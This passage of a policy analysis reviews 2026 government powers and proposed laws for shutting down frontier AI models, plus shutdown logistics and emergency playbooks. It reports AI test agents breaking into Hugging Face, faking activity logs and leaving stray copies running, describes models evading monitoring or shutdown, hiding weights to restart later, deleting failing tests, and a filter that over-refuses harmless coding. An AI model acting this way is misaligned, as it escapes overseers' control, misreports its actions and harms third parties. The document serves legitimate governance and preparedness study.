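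Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the report's one exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. A defender of the order could answer that the worry was that the bypass might unlock stronger abilities, since Fable runs on the same underlying model as Mythos. Anthropic says the method exposed none of those abilities.

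The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on it. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that by then the company had trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

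In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them. Anthropic's promises are therefore voluntary only in a narrow sense, and other companies could see what might follow a refusal. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a request from the government.

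### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner.

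The central legal question is whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control:

- The model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, are the clearest case. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would reach foreign employees and hardly anyone else.
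- Particular dangerous answers might count as technology if they contained information needed to develop or use some other controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
- Use of the running model in general is the weakest case, and the order covered all of it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

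The government's best answer is that access to Fable leaks technology in a way that access to ordinary cloud software does not. Someone who asks Fable enough questions can copy part of what it can do by training another model on its outputs, which is called *distillation*. *Harvard Law Review* responds by analogy that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

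The two provisions cited in the letter also have problems. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other deals with military intelligence in a specified set of countries, so it is a poor basis for cutting off a Canadian software tester. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the legal framework plausible on its face. That assessment seems generous for an order covering all use by foreigners, though fair for controls on the model weights.

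The order still achieved a shutdown within hours, despite its weak legal basis. Breaking export law is a crime, so a company that doubts an order has strong reason to obey first and challenge it later. A government in a real emergency could probably get the same result. The same process could also produce a mistaken shutdown, because the government published no finding that outsiders could check and gave Anthropic no hearing. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, so if the bypass really was dangerous, most of the danger remained.

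The order also restricted who could use a model, but the danger may lie in what the model does. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, no foreign national was operating them. An identical letter to OpenAI would have removed foreign staff from the test but let it continue.

In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it applied, which laws it relied on and how a company could appeal. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The order's 1 August deadline passed with no public framework.

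### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department did not involve an emergency. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude, its family of models, for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department wanted those limits removed. In late February 2026, Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force their removal. He wrote that they had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would restrict military business with it. He observed that the two threats treated Claude as both essential to national security and a danger.

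Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went ahead with the designation on 3 March, after Anthropic refused to lift the restrictions, according to Gulf Times. The military had used Claude during strikes on Iran shortly before. Anthropic says Hegseth praised the system as "exquisite" at a meeting on 24 February. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court when the June letter arrived.

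This is the clearest evidence so far that officials will use security powers over AI companies to win an argument about contract terms. It also affected how people read the June order. Hegseth celebrated that order as proof he had been right about Anthropic, and commentators wondered whether the government was singling the company out. Amazon's report gave Commerce a separate reason to act, so the timing does not prove retaliation. But a government that has recently used one security power as leverage will have more trouble convincing people that its next use is sincere, which would delay its response in a real crisis.

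### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. Its AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The office can do this through the company's interface or by examining the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation with a formal alert.

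Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the Commerce Department, the Commission has a statute that specifically covers AI models and lists its powers over them.

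These powers suit a danger that develops over weeks. The AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model. Companies normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, which would be far too long for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. The Commission can shorten or skip this step in urgent cases, but it would still depend on the company to carry out its request, and any fine would come long after the damage.

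The Act mostly does not cover models still in testing, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission might argue that a test falls into that category once its agents reach the public internet. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

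The Commission has a better argument when a company tests a model it already sells. OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased prototype, so the duties on marketed models could apply to Sol if OpenAI had put it on the European market by then. Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission should therefore at least know that large models are coming, though it will learn little from a notification about what the finished model can do.

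### What existing law does not reach

Existing powers are weakest over a model that a company has built but not released. An American export order could bar foreign researchers from using it, and section 705 could make the company describe it. Neither would stop a team of American citizens, or the model itself, from continuing the work. An export order might also remove people who could fix the problem, as Rozenshtein warned in June. If recursive self-improvement began with such a model, these laws would let officials get some information about it but give them very little power to intervene.

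Once a developer has published a model's weights, a government has nobody to send the order to. American export rules generally exempt published software, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from sale, but that does not affect copies people have already downloaded. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. This argument is right about downloaded weights, but the Fable order shows that it is too strong for a model that runs only on computers its developer controls.

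Using the powers at home can also widen this gap. The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models with published weights, which the Commerce Department cannot shut off by sending a letter.

The US government relies mostly on its control over chips to influence computing abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It also formally repeals a Biden-era rule that would have put some model weights under export control but was never enforced.

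The new rule can slow a foreign developer's next training run, but it does not let American officials switch off machines that are already running. If agents had copied themselves to a data centre in another country, officials could pressure an American owner of the machines, perhaps through IEEPA. If the owner was foreign, they would have to ask that country's government, whose laws might have the same gaps.

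## Proposed laws to let governments shut down AI models

Since July 2026, members of Congress and the governor of California have proposed laws that would close some of these gaps. Two House bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, have complete texts. The others are an outline of a House bill, a Senate draft and a set of recommendations from California. None is law yet.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

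Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to maintain the technical means to cut off a user, stop a model from answering requests, or shut it down completely. A company without these controls could be fined up to $2 million a day.

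The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use the controls after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
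- A model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

A model that pursues an unintended goal qualifies even if it does no harm. Read literally, that could include a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished. The department's response would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out shutting down a major model over one deleted test, but the department itself would decide what was proportionate.

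The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a cybersecurity test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the department could argue that a test is no longer controlled once agents are attacking another company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could side with OpenAI. The text on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the gap. Congress could fix it by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

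The bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order and no conditions for lifting one. A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill has no procedure for restoring a model if the company fixes the fault after these deadlines.

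A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers (about $1.4 million). A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay the fine and keep running the model. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would probably worry a large company more.

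### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could stop a company from developing the model or using it internally, as well as from offering it to customers. That would fill the largest gap in existing law. The bill's lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

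Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control. The bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending", so the secretary would have wide discretion to decide how soon the harm must be expected.

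This trigger can be met before any harm occurs, but its damage threshold is high. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the emergency power requires a catastrophic risk, whereas a company would have to report an escape even if it harmed nobody. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably have required a report. But to order a shutdown, the secretary would have had to show that the agents could foreseeably go on to cause a far larger disaster.

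The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Officials could raise that number by regulation but could not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

An order would come in two stages. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and could skip the usual warning if the danger was too close. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the shutdown, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, but the secretary would have to lift any order once the risk had passed or the company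 had met the order's conditions.

The bill's weakest part is judicial review during the first 45 days. Unless a company claimed that the law was unconstitutional, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never review it. The company could ask for a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where the secretary would have to justify the order, but the department could take 30 days to decide. The June 2026 restrictions on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown under this bill could end before any judge or hearing officer ruled on it.

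The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but would not need that official's agreement. A technical assessment would be required only for a final order, and only if the secretary had already published assessment methods, so the secretary could avoid the requirement by not publishing any. Outside experts would have some influence, since the largest developers would have to hire licensed evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

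The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an order that bypassed the procedure. This is the bill's best protection against improvised shutdowns, though officials could try to avoid it by giving a different reason for the order. The June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could send the same letter and argue that the new law did not apply.

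### Proposals without a complete bill

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would provide emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", give companies due process and leave states free to adopt stronger rules. The sponsors are still asking experts for advice on the text.

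Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. Blocking a release is less disruptive than shutting down a model that people already use, but it would not help if a model escaped while its developer was testing it.

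California's proposals come from the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Governor Newsom released on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's summary, recommends that companies develop shutdown plans for someone else to verify, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsweek reports that the state envisages several layers of intervention rather than an on-off switch. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so it will be up to his successor and the legislature to turn these recommendations into law.

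Congress could block parts of the California plan by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about transparency, audits and incident reports. The act does not list emergency shutdowns among the rules it would block, so that part of the plan might still be allowed.

The table compares the five proposals. For the last three, "not stated" refers to the sponsors' announcement, the press report and the governor's summary.

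| Proposal | Trigger | Who orders | What they can order | Penalty | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred, outside testing | Secretary of homeland security | Cut off users, stop the model answering, shut it down | $2 million a day for lacking controls; $20 million a day for defying an order | None | Reconsideration by the department; federal appeals court |
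| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable without limit | Department hearing; federal court, mostly after a final order |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not stated | Stop a dangerous model | Civil penalties, amount not stated | Not stated | Due process promised, details not stated |
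| Senate draft | Government judges a model unsafe | Federal government, office not stated | Block a release | Not stated | Not stated | Federal court |
| California report | An emergency | The state, office not stated | Immediate shutdown | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Carrying out a shutdown order

A company that receives a shutdown order has to work out which models the order covers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so an order that named only Fable could leave the same system running under another name. An order under the FRONTIER Act would automatically cover modified versions of the named model and new models trained largely on its outputs. The Kill Switch Act has no such rule, so the department might need a second order for a lightly retrained copy.

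Engineers then have to find every running copy. A popular model may run in the developer's own data centres and on rented cloud servers, and staff may have launched other copies for experiments. Some systems also restart a program automatically when it stops. OpenAI was still finding a stray version on its own systems ten days after it began stopping the tests in July. A company would find and stop copies faster if it kept an up-to-date register of them and practised shutting them down. The Kill Switch Act requires the ability to shut down a model but does not require drills. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* rightly treats whether anyone has tested the procedure as a harder question than whether officials have the legal authority.

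Turning off the model does not undo what its agents have already done. They may have stolen passwords or installed ordinary programs on other people's computers, and those programs can keep running without the model. The developer would have to tell the affected organisations quickly so that they could change the passwords and remove the programs. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to notify the model's users and operators as far as practicable, but a victim such as Hugging Face may be neither.

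A company could also cut off every customer while continuing to train the same model or its successor. The Kill Switch Act does not mention training. Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill would not slow down how companies build models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act covers development, which includes training.

Pausing a training run is usually easy, since developers regularly save their progress and can resume from the last saved point. Proving that it has stopped is harder, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and an inspector cannot tell which from a data centre's electricity use alone. Inspectors would need access to the company's records of what each group of machines is doing. The Kill Switch Act requires the department to verify compliance through audits, inspections or other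 forensic work. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section relies on court orders and penalties and sets out no inspection procedure.

A hasty shutdown can also destroy evidence that investigators need, because switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may include an agent's latest instructions. The Kill Switch Act would make the company preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section has no equivalent duty. Someone could steal the saved weights and run the model, so companies should keep them offline and separate from the logs, especially since OpenAI's agents faked some of their activity logs in July.

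The hardest decisions involve people who rely on the model. If a hospital uses it to sort urgent scans and a power company uses it to predict demand, an abrupt shutdown could delay treatment or make blackouts more likely. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised this concern about business continuity soon after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill.

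The bill gives officials useful alternatives to a full shutdown, such as slowing the model down, disabling one dangerous ability, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. But an earlier version may have the same fault, and a hospital that has never practised with its backup may struggle to use it in an emergency.

The bill's safeguard for these customers also applies at the wrong stage. Homeland Security must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules. When it issues an order, the bill requires only that the response be proportionate to the incident, with no separate duty to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would cause. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary limit an order to particular users or purposes, so the secretary could exempt hospitals but is not required to consider it. Either bill would be safer if companies had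 to keep a list of customers who could not safely lose service, with a tested substitute for each.

### Why an order cannot recall released or stolen weights

A model's weights are a computer file. Anyone with a complete copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's servers, permission or help. People can also modify their copies, for example by removing safeguards, and pass them on.

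Lieu said in August that the Kill Switch Act, as written, would not affect open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. The FRONTIER Act applies to the developer and anyone who knowingly works with the developer to violate an order. It could stop a business partner from running the model on the developer's behalf, but not someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded it. A thief or a foreign intelligence service with a copy of the model would ignore the order.

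If a company had published a model's weights only hours earlier, a shutdown order could still slow their spread, since the company could take down its download page. Officials could also ask cloud companies not to run the model, which would matter most for models too large for ordinary computers. These measures would become less useful as more people obtained copies.

The Kill Switch Act lists a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of loss of control. Officials might then have only minutes to stop the model from copying the weights elsewhere, so company staff need standing authority to cut the connection without waiting for a government order. Strong security around the weights and a power to stop a release in advance would reduce this danger more than a larger fine for ignoring a shutdown order.

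### California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement

California also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's summary defines as AI designing its successor "without human input". Unlike a shutdown order, which would stop a particular model in an emergency, a cap would limit a kind of research at every company it covered, before any emergency. Those companies' models would continue to answer customers' questions and write ordinary software.

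The summary does not specify how the state would measure the limit. The state could restrict the computing power a company gives to AI-directed research, require people to approve each new model before training starts, or limit the share of research that AI completes with little supervision. Each measure has an obvious workaround. A company facing a rule against research "without human input" could hire someone to approve the AI's decisions without reading them. A limit on computing power would be harder to evade in this way, but it might also restrict automated safety research.

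A cap's large advantage over a shutdown is that it would already be in force if AI research sped up faster than officials could respond. It would also apply equally to rival companies, so none would lose ground by obeying. But California could enforce it only against companies within its jurisdiction, and a developer might move the restricted research to another state or country.

The cap would also be a lasting restriction rather than an emergency measure, and it would hold back research even in years when nothing went wrong. The legislature should therefore debate it as ordinary regulation, specifying how the limit is measured and when it will be reconsidered. If the state treated the cap as an emergency power, officials could impose a long-term limit on research with only the brief scrutiny suited to a shutdown lasting days.

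### Would a new law make emergency powers too normal?

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Kevin Frazier warns that growing fear of catastrophic AI risks may lead state and federal officials to misuse emergency powers, and that using these powers could become normal before any actual emergency occurs.

Senator Bernie Sanders planned to call AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). He also plans to reintroduce legislation next year to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A senator's speech doesn't activate any legal powers, and voting on a ban would be ordinary lawmaking. But if people get used to calling AI in general an emergency, a president may find it easier to declare one over a minor incident.

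Supporters of the bills reply that officials are already improvising. LawAI argues that even if the June export order was justified, the government's surprise, its reliance on questionable powers and its failure to give the company due process show the need for legislation as soon as possible. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu published a supporter's statement praising the sponsors for acting before a crisis forces a decision. Obernolte made a similar argument for his bill with Trahan, saying in a statement from his office that it would give developers "clear rules of the road".

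A clear law is safer than improvising with existing powers only if it replaces those powers. The Kill Switch Act would leave them all in place and add another, with a broad definition of loss of control and no expiry date. A president could then use whichever power was most convenient. Frazier's warning applies strongly to that bill but less to the FRONTIER Act, which would require written reasons, make orders expire and stop officials from using other laws for the same purpose.

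Frazier could still object that the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act before a danger has caused harm, but this is also the bill's main advantage over a trigger that requires harm to have occurred. The bill would be more convincing if a judge could review a provisional order within days. The secretary could still order an immediate shutdown, but would have to defend it in court while the model was off.

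## Response plans and exercises

A shutdown order deals with only part of an AI emergency. Officials also have to find every copy of the model, warn the people it has harmed, ask other countries for help and decide when the danger has passed. A *playbook* is a written plan for who does each of these things, and in what order, once an event triggers it. Governments have long had such plans for floods and epidemics. Researchers have drafted frameworks and run exercises for AI emergencies, and China has added AI to its national emergency plan.

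### What a playbook contains

A playbook starts with a trigger, which can have several levels so that officials can act on a warning without declaring an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in February 2026, offers such a scale. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in AI products already in use, and Level 3 covers repeated incidents that follow the same pattern. At Level 5, the means of control have failed, corrections do not work and few ways to contain the harm remain. A playbook could require a phone call at Level 2 and a meeting of ministers at Level 4. It is unclear where the Hugging Face break-in would fall, because it began in a company's own test and the scale mostly describes products in use.

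The plan then lists whom to call first, including the lead agency, the developer, cloud companies and foreign counterparts, with a deputy for each. These people need a way to talk that does not rely on ordinary networks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which players realised that rogue AI agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.

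The main part of the plan sets out decisions hour by hour at first and then day by day. The US government's 2016 *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* lists questions to ask, the agencies that can answer each one, and the decisions that may have to go to the National Security Council. It also includes sample documents for the meetings.

Lawyers can draft much of the paperwork in advance, including the shutdown order, the request to a foreign government and the notice that a company must preserve its records, so that officials only have to fill in the facts. Drafting early also gives lawyers time to discover when a statute does not cover the case. That gap was the main weakness of the June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos.

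The playbook also has to specify when the response ends, who decides that, and on what evidence. Otherwise the people running the response decide for themselves how long to keep their powers.

### An unreleased model on rented computers abroad

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a useful test for any government. If an unreleased frontier model had copied itself to rented cloud computers, who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom would that agency consult, and what law would let it stop the model?

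Suppose a cloud company in another country investigates a large server rental paid for with a stolen card. It finds files there that an American developer recognises as its own unreleased model. The timetable below is an illustration, not any government's actual plan.

| Time | Decisions | Who acts | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Confirm that the files match; cut the machines off from the internet but leave them running | Cloud company and developer | A digital fingerprint of the weights; contacts who answer at night |
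| Hours 1–6 | Pause the developer's own copies; replace exposed passwords; alert the host country | Developer and lead agency | A register of copies; a named counterpart abroad |
| Hours 6–24 | Find out whether a thief or the model itself moved the files; look for other copies | Technical investigators and other cloud companies | Access to the developer's systems; permission to share account details |
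| Days 2–3 | If the cloud company has refused to help, ask the host government to compel it | Ministers in both countries | Draft requests and orders; an agreement on urgent cases |
| Day 4 onwards | Keep searching; help victims; review each restriction | Lead agency | Written conditions for standing down |

The first hour after a model escapes matters most. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period when the model still depends on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet copied itself elsewhere. The quickest response in that period is probably to enforce a contract rather than use an emergency power. Cloud companies' terms usually let them suspend a customer who pays with a stolen card, so the company could act while the two governments were still working out whom to call.

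Leaving the machines running preserves evidence, but this is safe only if engineers are sure the machines are isolated. If they have any doubt, they should switch the machines off and accept the loss of evidence.

American officials have no direct way to compel a foreign-owned cloud company to act, and formal requests for legal help between countries often take months. Members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime keep a contact point open around the clock, but that network exists to preserve and collect evidence. To get a foreign data centre switched off within hours, a government would need a prior agreement with the host country. If the host government had stolen the model, it would be unlikely to cooperate, and the United States would have to fall back on sanctions and chip controls.

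Deciding when to end an emergency response is also difficult. Gruetzemacher distinguishes *containment*, which stops a model from operating freely, from *threat neutralisation*, which ensures it cannot start again. He warns that a capable model might split its weights across many home devices and leave behind a small program to restart it once the news suggested that people had become less vigilant. He notes that the only sure remedy would be to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely, which would be extremely costly.

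Under that reasoning, emergency powers could last forever, because nobody can prove that no hidden copy exists. A playbook should therefore set a standard that investigators can meet. In this example, they might have to explain how the model got out, close that route, check every account linked to the stolen card, and see no further activity for 30 days. After that, ordinary law would govern any remaining search.

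### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher also argues that accidents need a different response than AI systems that deliberately resist people. In an accident, AI systems might interact too quickly for anyone to intervene, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. He recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic devices that disconnect systems before people investigate. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A circuit breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected.

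An adversary can adapt to an automatic response, so here he proposes escalating steps that need approval from increasingly senior officials. The mildest class of incident calls for measures within a single data centre. In the middle class, officials could shut down whole computing clusters or parts of the internet. In the most severe, they would cut off electricity and industrial production, which could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people.

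The framework does not cover detection or verification, but officials need both to choose a response. If they cannot tell an accident from deliberate resistance, they will not know which half of the plan to use. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders the most severe measures, but he concedes that officials may not reach it quickly. Since most early alarms are likely to be false, a plan to cut off a country's electricity could easily do more harm than the AI system it was meant to stop.

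His proposals for resilience look more useful. They include manual shutdown controls for energy systems, hardware that carries out commands from autonomous systems only with human authorisation, and more secure supplies of food and medicine. Some of these would also help in an ordinary blackout or cyberattack. Officials would also be less afraid to order a shutdown if people could live through it.

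Companies need their own response plans. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Published in July 2025, it recommended that developers define how staff should escalate a warning, and rehearse doing so. OpenAI promised clearer escalation rules only after the Hugging Face break-in a year later. Gruetzemacher considers *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, more specific than the RAND study.

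### What players in a rehearsal asked for

Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, to find out what officials would want in a crisis. Across the four runs, fifty people played the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

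The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted a response forceful enough to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. A government can hardly do both, and a wrong guess could antagonise the country whose help it needed most. The players therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

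They wanted five playbooks:

- messages to the public
- rapid contact with other countries
- selective shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure
- continuing AI research during a cyberattack, so as to build better defences
- rules for fighting an AI system

Some thought it might be necessary to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the response depended on.

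The players also said that the United States had not thought such a plan through or built the means to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes Peter Huang, who attended another simulation, as saying, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual".

Wasil and colleagues had raised the same problem in July 2024. They noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk, and they asked for written plans with triggers, regular drills, and a clearer division of responsibilities. If a model seemed about to start an intelligence explosion, they wanted the government, within 48 hours, to halt its development, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together.

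They expected much larger steps to follow. They thought the government would probably nationalise AI development and seek an agreement with China. A response that began by halting one model's development could therefore end with the state running an industry, and legislators should know that before they approve the first step.

Parts of that review are now out of date. It relied on reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order, but Trump revoked the order, and state laws have only partly replaced those duties. The crisis it imagined also looks closer. The scenario begins with AI making a company's research two to three times faster, which is close to the speed-up METR found at Anthropic in 2026. In the next stage, research runs ten times faster.

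### Planning by capability instead of likelihood

Governments usually plan for disasters by listing possible ones, estimating the probability and damage of each, and preparing for those that rank highest. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging dangers more than two years away and any judged rarer than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this ranking method suits AI badly because experts' forecasts differ by orders of magnitude.

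*Capability-based planning* starts with what a government must be able to do. A model might end up on rented computers because of a thief, a careless engineer or its own actions. In every case somebody has to find it and cut it off, so a government can build that ability without knowing which cause is most likely.

The group's August 2026 study compares scenarios with capabilities in a grid. The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, the group chose three features, each with two possible values, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether the AI is in few hands or many, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place. This design would give 32 scenarios, though the paper elsewhere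 gives totals of 28 and 29.

The aim is for the scenarios to be as varied as possible. Twelve of the 15 national scenarios that American planners used in the mid-2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities they drew up.

The grid also lists 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. For each scenario, raters ask whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score how much it would help and how much harm it would do.

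So far the researchers have rated only 13 of the 65, none more than twice. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of those 13, with no substitute for any of the 12. All but one of the 13 generally had to be prepared in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Existing agencies can do more about biological attacks and cyberattacks.

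A response that needs 12 things to work is fragile. If each has an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 will work only 28% of the time (0.9^12). If each has a 99% chance, all 12 will work 89% of the time. A government that is good at one of these tasks is probably good at others, which would make complete success somewhat more likely than this calculation suggests. An incomplete response might also prevent some of the harm, so the group's statement that a single gap "voids the response" seems too strong.

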